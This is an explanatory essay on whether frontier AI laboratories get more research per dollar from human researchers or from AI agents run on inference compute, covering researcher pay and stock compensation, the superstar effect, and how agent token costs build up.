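# AI researcher pay and the economics of replacing researchers with inference compute

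## The choice between hiring researchers and running agents

Frontier AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models of their day. They make progress partly by buying more chips and partly by doing research to get better models out of the same chips. For most of the field's history, the only way to get more research was to hire more people, and some researchers now earn a million dollars a year or more. The laboratories can now also run their own models as automated researchers, on chips they would otherwise use for something else. Both options are expensive, and it is not obvious which gives more research for the money.

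Research staff fall roughly into two groups. Researchers come up with ideas for improving a model, decide which to try, design the tests and judge whether the results mean anything. Research engineers write and maintain the software for these tests, which includes keeping a training program running across thousands of chips that stall and fail. Many people do both jobs, and titles differ from company to company.

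A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are small units of text, code or images. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Inference is running a trained model, and inference compute is the computing power this takes, as distinct from the power used for training. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. Most experiments in this field are training runs, in which engineers train a small model with and without some change and compare the two versions.

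Suppose a researcher suspects that changing the order of a model's training data would make training cheaper. Someone has to code the change, launch a dozen small runs, restart the ones that crash, compare the results and decide whether the gain would hold at full scale. A person might need a week for this. An agent can also do much of it, in which case the laboratory pays for the tokens the agent generates while it edits code and reads logs. The laboratory pays for the chip-hours of the training runs whether a person or an agent launches them.

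### What goes into AI research

Comparing only salaries with token costs leaves out the cost of experimental compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider three inputs to AI research: human labour, experimental compute (computing power for research runs that test ideas) and inference compute for automated researchers. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. On one simple version of this measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

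A shortage of any of the three inputs can limit what the others produce. If agents can do some parts of the research process but lack the judgement for the rest, adding agents leaves more unfinished work for the same few people. Cunningham and colleagues note that each further unit of inference compute is then worth less when it grows out of proportion to the staff. A shortage of chips for experiments can have the same effect, because agents would produce ideas that they could not test.

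### The question in exact terms

When does a dollar of inference buy more research progress than a dollar of salary? Write research progress as a function F(L, E, K), where L is hours of human labour, E is experimental compute and K is inference compute for agents. Let w be the full cost of an hour of labour and p the price of a unit of inference compute. The next dollar does more good as inference when

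(extra progress from one more unit of K) ÷ p > (extra progress from one more hour of L) ÷ w

In an invented example, another $10,000 of salary would make training 0.010% more efficient and another $10,000 of inference would make it 0.012% more efficient, so the laboratory should buy the inference. Both gains depend on how much of each input the laboratory already has, and they normally shrink as it buys more. Inference could therefore be the better purchase for the first million dollars but not for the tenth million. The gains also depend on each other, since a researcher who directs twenty agents may be worth more than one who directs none. The laboratory could also spend the money on experiments, which should be judged by the same comparison of gain per dollar.

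Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. An agent that matches a good researcher but costs ten times as much does not meet this definition. They add that a laboratory could reach this point and still employ researchers, because of regulation or because companies are slow to change how they work.

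Replacing a task is often confused with replacing a job. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Over the preceding year, Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170%, to approximately 5,300. So the company kept hiring while agents took over most of a task that had filled much of its engineers' working week. This is weak evidence about research jobs, since the headcount includes sales staff and lawyers, and revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same year. But simple arithmetic also shows why automating a task doesn't necessarily replace the job. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and agents do all of it at no cost, the remaining 60% still needs a person, who can do at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much work as before. The laboratory gains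 the value of the freed hours, but it saves the salary only if agents can also do the other 60%.

People also confuse the average cost of work with the cost of the next unit. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts illustrate the difference. The company filed to sell shares to the public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, and added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme and $5.0 billion spent on computing capacity rented for short terms. Anthropic pays "significantly more" for this capacity than for similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's whole compute bill for the quarter at nearly $10 billion,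 so about half of it went on the more expensive short-term capacity.

Suppose, for illustration, that capacity costs $1.00 per unit under a long contract and $1.50 short-term. If spending is split evenly between the two, the average cost is $1.20 per unit, but an additional unit bought short-term costs $1.50. An analyst who used the average cost would price the next agent 20% too low.

The error can also run the other way. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon include minimum payments that it owes regardless of use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so running an agent on an idle chip would add almost nothing to the bill. But idle chips seem to be rare, since the company says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can serve. The true price of a chip is then its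 opportunity cost, the value of its best other use, which need not equal either contract price. The next researcher can also differ from the average one, either because attracting her takes a higher offer or because somebody is already working on the best ideas.

### How laboratories divide their budgets

Laboratories' current spending gives a first hint of how much researchers and compute each matter to progress. A company that divided its budget perfectly would get the same progress from the last dollar spent on each input, so each input's share of spending would show how much it matters. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measure the growth of research effort as the average growth of three inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. If staff took 25% of the research budget and grew by 10%, while compute took 75% and grew by 20%, research effort would have grown by 17.5%. The shares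 are a rough guide because real companies do not divide their budgets perfectly, especially when pay and AI capability change every few months.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The two Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

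| Millions of US dollars (share of expenses) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference for customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | within the row above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

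If every employee at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai counted as a researcher, researchers would account for 25% of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and research compute, and 28% of Z.ai's. Both shares are a little below a 2024 estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries.

The Anthropic column is less reliable. Epoch AI worked from press reports of the company's projections, inferred the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin, and could not separate staff from other costs. Anthropic's prospectus later showed operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Epoch AI's two compute rows add up to $6.8 billion, which is close to the reported figure. But everything other than compute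 cost $5.3 billion, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate, which lowers compute's share of the total from 70% to 58%.

That share has since fallen slightly further. From January to September 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, or 55%, according to figures in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The other 45% covers staff but also items such as cloud resellers' commissions and the donation programme, so the lower share does not mean that spending on staff is catching up with spending on compute. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic spends about $7.5 million a year on compute per employee. Much of that compute serves customers, but the figure helps explain why even a very large salary can look small next to compute spending.

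Anthropic's reported expenses are far below its true labour costs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that the company booked $1.2 billion of stock-based pay in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Neither figure includes restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees earn over several years. Accounting rules let Anthropic leave these out until its IPO goes through. At the end of June 2026, $23.7 billion of this expense had not yet been recorded, almost twice the company's total operating expenses for 2025.

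### Where the research compute goes

The rows for research compute do not distinguish between training a product and searching for ideas, and only the search competes directly with agents. Denain and Wu (2026) tried to separate the two in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A final training run is the one that produces the model a company releases. To calculate its cost for MiniMax and Z.ai models, they divided the estimated number of arithmetic operations in training by the number a chip performs in an hour at realistic efficiency, then multiplied by an hourly rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip. For instance, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips that achieve a quarter of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. They then compared each company's total with its spending on research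 compute, allowing one quarter between the spending and the release.

Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Epoch AI earlier estimated OpenAI's 2024 share at 9.6% of about $5 billion. The companies spent the remaining 77% to 90% on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, tests of ideas before the final run, and models they never released.

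MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, though they consider that a lower bound. They also note that the percentages measure spending, not computation. Experiments crash and wait in queues, so a dollar spent on them yields fewer chip operations than a dollar spent on final training. These caveats don't change the main finding, because even the highest of the three shares would have to more than double before final runs took half the money.

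The large remainder of the compute matters most to the choice between people and agents, because a laboratory can move those chips from one research use to another without affecting the model it is about to release. This pool is also growing quickly. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier, while serving customers took at most 27% of the compute bill. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

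The most important number here is the share of research spending that already goes to agents, and outsiders do not know it. Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared resource and does not publish the split between training, research and serving. Cunningham and colleagues list the available evidence for every input, but their entry for the share of inference compute in research spending is "No data available". A few weeks after their paper, Epoch AI reported that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices (the list prices per token that outside customers pay), had recently been doubling roughly every month. That growth rate does not show how large the spending is, and it could still be small.

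Without the share, the comparison has to start from the hourly costs of a researcher and of agent work, including what thinking, failure and checking add to the agent's cost. These figures give the budget at which one option overtakes the other. The comparison then has to account for experiments, which compete with agents for the same chips. The result can then be tested against how laboratories use their staff and compute.

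## What an hour of a frontier researcher costs, and why

The best-paid AI researchers earn several hundred times as much as the worst-paid. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay: about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, about $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs, and more than $30 million for the few most sought-after. Professors earn more than postdocs but less than researchers at frontier labs.

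The estimates get less reliable as the pay rises. Epoch AI took postdoctoral pay from a US National Science Foundation report and based professors' pay on a 2024 survey of computer scientists. For laboratory researchers, it used figures for two grades of OpenAI researcher from Levels.fyi, a website where employees post their own pay. The $30 million figure comes from news reports, which often rely on anonymous sources and do not always make clear how many years an offer covers.

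### From a year's pay to an hour's

An agent is billed by the token, so comparing it with a researcher requires an hourly price for the researcher. The usual convention is a working year of 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks of 40 hours. At that rate, a salary of $300,000 comes to $150 an hour, the wage METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, assumes for human experts. A researcher paid $1.2 million a year costs $600 an hour, and one paid $30 million costs $15,000 an hour.

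These hourly costs depend on how many hours a researcher works and which of them are counted. Someone who earns $1.2 million and works 60 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, costs $400 an hour. If she works 2,000 hours a year but spends 800 of them on meetings, interviews and email, each of the remaining 1,200 hours of research costs $1,000. Estimates of how long a task takes a person normally count only the time spent on the task, so the cost per hour of research is often the fairer one to compare with the cost of running an AI agent.

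Besides salaries, employers pay payroll taxes and the cost of health insurance, offices, equipment and recruiting. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI projected spending $89.31 million on staff in 2022, $416.45 million on computing and data, and $38.75 million on other operating expenses. That is 43 cents of other expenses for every dollar spent on staff. The true overhead per employee was probably lower, since some of those expenses may have had little to do with the number of staff.

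A percentage like this overstates overheads at the top of the pay scale, where it would add $13 million a year for a researcher paid $30 million. Most overheads grow with the number of people, not with their pay, so a fixed sum per head makes more sense. An allowance of $100,000 a year, for example, adds $50 an hour. That raises the cost of the $300,000 employee by a third, the $1.2 million employee by about 8%, and the $30 million employee by almost nothing. The allowance excludes chips for experiments, since an agent's experiments need them too.

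### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend per employee

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's share listing. Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that the company had about 5,300 employees and spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, including benefits and payroll taxes. At that rate, an average employee costs $1.29 million a year, or $646 an hour. Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026) puts the monthly cost at $106,920 per employee.

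This calculation uses the headcount at the end of the quarter, which understates the average cost per head at a company that is hiring quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If its staff grew steadily over the year to September, it employed about 4,700 people on average during the quarter, and the cost per head was nearer $1.45 million a year, or $725 an hour. Typical researchers may cost more than this company-wide average, but Anthropic does not publish a breakdown.

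About $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.711 billion was stock. Without it, the average employee cost about $461,000 a year, or $231 an hour. But the reported stock expense leaves out restricted stock units, which Anthropic had to start recording when it went public on November 19, 2026. The article *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* puts the immediate charge for these units at $8.2 billion, with another $24.1 billion to follow over about two years.

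The cost of an employee's next hour should include the $24.1 billion but not the $8.2 billion, which pays for work already done. If Anthropic expensed the $24.1 billion evenly over two years and kept 5,300 employees, it would add nearly $2.3 million a year per employee, or about $1,140 an hour. The average hour would then cost around $1,800, almost three times the figure in the headlines. This estimate is crude because the expense will not be spread evenly and new employees will receive new grants.

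OpenAI's figures are similar but less certain, because they come from press reports of documents the company showed to investors. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports average stock-based pay of $1.5 million in 2025 across roughly 4,000 employees, or $750 an hour excluding salary. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that stock pay was 46.2% of revenue at OpenAI, compared with 14.6% at Alphabet, 5.9% at Meta and an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies.

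OpenAI has also changed its terms to keep staff. CTech reported that in August 2025 it gave members of its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars. It also dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months before any of their stock vested, or became theirs outright, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*.

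### How to count stock

Stock makes up most of these totals, and granting it costs existing shareholders money even though the company pays no cash. Suppose a company has a million shares worth $1,000 each and gives a researcher 1,000 new ones. The company is no more valuable than before, so the existing shareholders now own a slightly smaller part of it and have lost about $1 million between them. The company could also have sold those 1,000 shares to investors and spent the $1 million on inference. A comparison between a researcher and compute should therefore count her stock at its full value.

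Leaving out stock makes employees look much cheaper. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic stated in its amended filing that its own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses in April 2026. Those expenses excluded stock. Including it made the third quarter's personnel bill 2.8 times as large.

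Choosing which share price to use is harder. Anthropic's filing lists individual awards only for executives, but these show how much the choice matters. In June 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received 1,717,000 restricted stock units, which the company valued at $9.26 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the same units at about $30.3 million at the end of that year. At the listing price of $83 a share, they were worth $142.5 million. The units vest quarterly over three years, so the company's original valuation comes to about $3.1 million a year.

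The right stock value for a hiring decision is the value on the grant date, because the laboratory could have sold the shares for that amount instead. The current price matters more for someone already on staff, because an employee who leaves normally gives up unvested stock, which saves the shareholders what it is now worth.

The two methods can give very different answers. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received total pay of $720,250 in 2025, or $360 an hour. When he joined in 2024, he also received options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each, and one forty-eighth of them vests each month. At $83 a share, a month's portion is worth about $23.8 million, or more than $140,000 for each hour he works. That figure is so high because the shares rose to more than sixty times his option price, not because Anthropic agreed to pay a finance chief that much.

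NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* multiplies the 2.8 billion shares set aside for staff by $83 and divides by 5,300 to get an average of $43.9 million per employee. Treated as a year's pay, that would be about $22,000 an hour, but the average covers several years of grants, some not yet vested, and most of the value comes from the rise in the share price. It also leaves out the average of $2.91 a share that employees must pay to exercise their options, which would lower the result by only about $1 million.

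The average also hides large differences between employees. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires were in line for $100 million or more. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ* puts the number at about 600, citing Hill.com, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, and adds that about 2,800 employees held more than $10 million. Hill.com's chief executive, Andrew Benson, says that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 probably did much better than a senior one who joined in early 2026. Because these fortunes depend heavily on when people joined, they are a poor guide to what the laboratory must pay for its next researcher.

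### Meta's offers

The largest reported sums come from summer 2025, when Meta tried to catch up with its rivals by recruiting their researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million. He had an interest in making this claim, since it made his staff look valuable and Meta look desperate. Epoch AI describes the offers as alleged. If the offers were real, a $100 million bonus would come to $12,500 an hour for a researcher who stayed four years, or $50,000 an hour for one who stayed a year.

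Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, received the most famous offer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered him up to $1.5 billion, assuming the highest bonuses and a strong share price. He turned it down but joined Meta some months later for undisclosed pay, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which summarises the Journal's account. Dünya's *Zuckerberg’in peşinden koştuğu yapay zekâ yıldızı Meta’dan ayrılıyor* adds that the package covered six years and that Meta disputed the figures at the time.

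Later reports sometimes treat the offer as his actual pay. Kabir writes that Meta recruited a researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, while Dow Jones Newswires' *MORNING BRIEFING* (2026) reports only that Meta offered him such a package. The briefing's wording fits the Journal's account better. None of these reports establishes that Meta has paid any researcher a billion dollars.

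A headline pay package is a maximum, and people who leave early receive much less. Tulloch left Meta in September 2026 after about eleven months, having delayed his departure until the company had launched its new models and its assistant, Muse (Albergotti, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026). Even if he had accepted the original offer, and Meta had paid it in equal instalments, he would have collected at most about $230 million of the $1.5 billion.

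For their data on AI companies, You and colleagues grade figures from official sources as "confident", figures from credible news reports with inside sources as "likely", and less credible or very uncertain claims as "uncertain". The same scale works for pay:

| Pay | Per year | Per hour | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher (Epoch AI) | about $50,000 | $25 | Likely: estimate from official data |
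| Average Anthropic employee, without stock (Hale) | $461,000 | $231 | Confident: company filing |
| Average Anthropic employee, with reported stock (Hale) | $1.29 million | $646 | Confident, but leaves out restricted stock units |
| Average OpenAI employee, stock only (Fortune) | $1.5 million | $750 | Likely: press report of investor documents |
| Superstar researcher (Epoch AI) | over $30 million | over $15,000 | Uncertain: estimate from news reports |
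| Meta's offer to Tulloch (凤凰网, Dünya) | up to $250 million | up to $125,000 | Uncertain: disputed, and he declined it |

### The superstar effect

A researcher on $30 million earns 25 times as much as one on $1.2 million, but she need not be 25 times as good. In some occupations, a small difference in ability leads to a huge difference in pay, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Epoch AI gives two conditions for it: one person's work must reach a very large market, and a greater quantity of lesser work must be a poor substitute for the best.

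Music meets both conditions. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, Taylor Swift earned $60 million to $70 million from Spotify in 2025, while several other extremely popular singers earned $5 million to $25 million. She need not be several times better than they are to earn that much more, because one recording can reach every listener, and a fan who prefers her songs does not want two of somebody else's instead. A truck driver, by contrast, can drive only one truck at a time. In American wage data, a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times as much as the median driver, while an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor.

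A researcher's work can be worth more at a large AI laboratory because it is applied at a larger scale. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and a handful of models serve them all, so one improvement to a model can benefit every user. Savings on compute also grow with scale. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute, so a method that saved 1% of this would be worth $400 million a year. The same work would be worth only $400,000 a year to a start-up that spends $40 million a year on compute.

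On these figures, Anthropic could justify paying a researcher an extra $30 million a year if her ideas saved 0.075% more compute than the next candidate's. In 2025, when Anthropic's compute bill was $7.33 billion, the difference would have had to be 0.41%. The same advantage therefore became more than five times as valuable in about a year.

Reach leads to such high pay only because laboratories can't hire several cheaper researchers to do a star's work. Epoch AI explains why with the example of a laboratory that has room for ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of the ten, while a "merely very good" researcher gets them from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't make room for more experiments, so the laboratory still gets only two insights.

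Suppose, for illustration, that each insight is worth $20 million a year and a very good researcher costs $1.2 million. The star produces one more insight, so the laboratory would gain by choosing her at any pay below $21.2 million. She could earn nearly 18 times as much as her colleague for one and a half times the results. Now suppose that chips were plentiful and every researcher had ten slots of her own. Three very good researchers would then produce six insights, as many as two stars, for $3.6 million in total, so the laboratory would have no reason to pay a star more than $1.8 million. The difference between $1.8 million and $21.2 million is due entirely to the shortage of experiment slots.

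The example assumes that a group of very good researchers chooses experiments no better than one of them would. Whether that is realistic depends on the kind of mistakes they make. If each researcher misjudges ideas at random, pooling their opinions partly cancels out the mistakes, and five colleagues might together choose almost as well as the star. Pooling helps little if they all learned the same habits and share the same blind spots. Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers may coordinate and that they differ from one another, and both would weaken the effect.

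A star researcher's value to a laboratory also depends on how many stars it already employs. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers of equal ability search independently for ideas, and each finds new ones at a rate proportional to the number left. If one researcher finds half of the ideas within reach, a second adds a quarter and a third adds an eighth. A laboratory that already has several superstars should therefore pay much less for another. This helps explain why a researcher can be worth so much more to a laboratory that is behind than to one with a strong team.

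A star researcher's pay also depends on competition between laboratories, not just on her value to them. If only one laboratory existed, it would just have to beat her next-best job, perhaps a professorship. She can demand close to her full value only when several rich laboratories bid for her. Meta bid much more aggressively in 2025, and OpenAI paid its special bonuses that August. Researchers cannot have become many times more skilled over one summer, so competition must explain at least some of the increase in pay.

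### Other reasons for high pay

Differences in skill may still be large. Some researchers can reportedly make a "yolo run" work, meaning a training run that combines many untested changes and relies on intuition. Most people would have to test the changes one at a time. Skills can also multiply. A researcher who is 1.5 times as good as her colleagues at each of five things, such as inventing algorithms, writing reliable code and coordinating many chips, could be 7.6 times as productive if all five matter for every project. Epoch AI points out that multiplying skills produces a small number of very high earners, as does the superstar effect. The distribution of pay therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

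Epoch AI knows of no good direct measure of research ability. The closest attempts, such as METR's RE-Bench, use small, separate tasks like fine-tuning GPT-2, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and a lot of coordination. Without a better test, a claim that someone is a "10× researcher" rests mostly on reputation.

Trade secrets give laboratories another reason to pay for particular people. A researcher who changes employer knows which expensive experiments failed and which worked. If repeating them would cost $200 million, a rival might pay $50 million to someone who can help it avoid the failures. This knowledge goes out of date, and the new employer only needs to learn it once, so it would lead to large payments for people who move, probably at the start of the job. Signing bonuses of $100 million, if Meta really offered them, would fit this pattern.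 OpenAI's bonuses for existing staff fit it less directly, although the company may have paid them to stop staff from taking its secrets elsewhere.

Some of the highest earners are also managers. Noam Brown, one of the best-known researchers at OpenAI, has described himself as a manager. A manager who makes each of 50 researchers 10% more productive contributes as much as five extra researchers, which is worth $6 million a year if each costs $1.2 million. That is far less than $30 million, but it could explain a good part of the gap at laboratories where senior people direct large teams. Epoch AI expects that directing AI agents will further raise the pay of experienced research managers.

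Competition between laboratories could raise all of these premiums. Epoch AI suggests that the laboratories are racing to automate large parts of human work, a prize that might be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to the winner. If the prize were worth just $1 trillion, a researcher who raised a laboratory's chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million to it. But if a rival responds with an equally good hire, both laboratories' chances return to what they were, and both still have to pay their new researchers. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders spending huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. Such spending can make sense for each laboratory even if it does little for the field's progress.

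Laboratories may also overestimate how much the best people matter, as Epoch AI acknowledges. And not all of them set pay individually. Anthropic's seven cofounders together hold about $200 billion of stock in almost equal shares under a policy of internal pay parity (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). The seven probably did not contribute equally, so their fortunes reflect an agreement among founders and the company's success more than their individual work.

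The superstar effect best explains why such large gaps can persist, because it needs only small differences in ability and frontier laboratories are short of chips for experiments. Competition is the better explanation for the timing of the 2025 offers, which the superstar effect doesn't explain. Nobody has shown how much of the $30 million each cause accounts for.

### Which price an agent has to beat

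If scarce experiments make good judgement valuable, a top salary mainly pays for deciding what to test and understanding the results, so not every hour of the job is worth the same. Suppose a researcher on $30 million spends half her time writing and fixing code, and an agent takes this work over. Her pay averages $15,000 an hour, but the laboratory could have given the same code to an engineer on $1.2 million, who costs $600 an hour. If such an engineer is available, an agent that costs $2,000 for that hour's work is a bad purchase, however much the researcher earns.

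The agent does free some of her time, which can be worth more than the engineer's wage, depending on what she can do with it. If she has been choosing experiments in a hurry, another ten hours of thought might turn a wasted run into a useful one. But if she already chooses well and all ten slots are full, extra hours will add little until more chips are available. The $15,000 is an average over everything she does in a year, and the next free hour could be worth far less.

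The same reasoning applies to agents that can exercise research judgement themselves. Epoch AI points out that if a 100-to-1 pay gap reflected an equal gap in quality, simulating a top researcher could speed up research far more than simulating an average one. If small advantages cause most of the gap, the extra speed would be much smaller. An agent as good as the superstar with the ten slots would produce three insights where a very good researcher produces two. A thousand copies would still have to share the laboratory's ten slots, so they would not produce three thousand insights.

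Part of a top salary may pay for a researcher's knowledge of a competitor's secret results, or for keeping the researcher from joining a rival, rather than for research work. A laboratory cannot get either of these from a model, however capable, so a comparison of salaries with the cost of inference compute should exclude that part.

For most work that agents could take over, the relevant comparison is therefore ordinary research and engineering pay. By the figures here, that ranges from $150 an hour for an engineer who earns $300,000 a year to about $1,800 an hour for an average Anthropic employee, counting all stock. The $15,000 hourly figure is relevant only to an agent that can choose experiments better than a lab's existing staff.

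## What an hour of agent work costs

The cost of an hour of agent work depends on how many tokens the agent uses and what it accomplishes with them. Outsiders have only API prices to work with, but a lab's own cost per token can differ.

### How the bill builds up

At each step of a task, the model reads all the text so far, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier commands, then writes its next command. A program called a harness runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness has to resend the whole text each time.

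Processing the same text from scratch at every step would be wasteful. Providers therefore keep a processed copy in a cache and charge much less for reading it back. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the cost of one step as

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O

R is the number of tokens the model reads from the cache, W is the number of new tokens the harness stores there, U is the number of new input tokens it does not store, and O is the number of tokens the model generates. Each p is the price of one token of that kind. The standard prices per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are $0.20 for cache reads, $5 for cache writes, $4 for uncached input and $20 for output. Park and colleagues paid 10% more because they used a regional service on Amazon's cloud.

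Suppose an agent running on Opus 5.5 starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and takes 100 steps. At each step it generates 400 tokens and gets 1,100 back from its tools, so the text grows by 1,500 tokens. Over the whole job, the model reads about 9.3 million tokens from the cache ($1.85), the harness stores 168,500 tokens there ($0.84), and the model generates 40,000 tokens ($0.80). The job costs about $3.50 in total, compared with about $38.50 without a cache.

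If the job took 200 steps, it would cost $9.90, nearly three times as much, because the later steps reread a longer text. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in real sessions, where cache reads made up 13% to 30% of the cost when the text was short and 53% to 73% when it was long. Among sessions of similar length, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much as those with fewer.

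Coding agents take in far more tokens than they generate. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that at one company using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Opus model took in 15.31 billion tokens and generated 20.2 million. Requests averaged about 480,000 input tokens and 630 output tokens. Caching reduced the cost by 88.6%.

Some of this reading is unnecessary. In Park and colleagues' tests, agents later used only 27% of the tokens that their tools returned, but the harness (the software around the model) kept sending the rest. Park and colleagues cut costs by up to 35% by trimming the text and combining steps. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, often cost twice as much as a very simple harness but solved about as many tasks.

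The cost also varies by chance between attempts at the same task, so a useful price has to be an average over many runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models attempted 500 software repairs four times each. The most expensive of the four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. The agents' predictions of their own costs were also inaccurate, and consistently too low.

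Running several copies at once multiplies the hourly bill, but it can make a job cheaper. In the example above, two agents that take 100 steps each would cost $7 in total, while one agent that takes 200 would cost $9.90. Splitting a job saves money only if each part can be done without the history of the others. Park and colleagues estimated that separating such parts would save 2% of the cost in the shortest sessions and 30% in the longest.

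### Running time and work done

An "hour of agent work" can mean an hour of the agent's running time or the amount of work a person would do in an hour, and the two can cost very different amounts.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the running costs of 15 models on 77 difficult computing tasks, with a limit of three hours per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $397 per task and spent 83 minutes on model calls, or about $286 per hour of model time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, cost $68 for 80 minutes, or about $51 an hour. Hunyuan hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, cost about $2 an hour.

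These rates are upper limits because Li and colleagues did not apply a discount for caching, which could make the true rates several times lower. The rates are also averages over runs that got more expensive as they went on. Across all the models, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and the third for 51%.

Whether $286 per running hour is cheap or expensive depends on how much work the agent gets done. Its cost per human-hour of work is the bill for a task divided by the number of hours a person would need to do it. If an agent that costs $50 per running hour spends 20 minutes on a task that would take a person two hours, the bill is about $17, or $8.33 per human-hour. If the same agent needs four hours for a task that would take a person one hour, it costs $200 per human-hour.

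The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times skilled contractors on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

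METR's contractors have little background on each task, so they probably take longer than a laboratory's own staff would. Suppose an engineer could fix her own program in 30 minutes, but a contractor would need an hour. An agent that fixes it replaces only half an hour of her work, so its cost per hour of her work is twice the figure based on METR's times.

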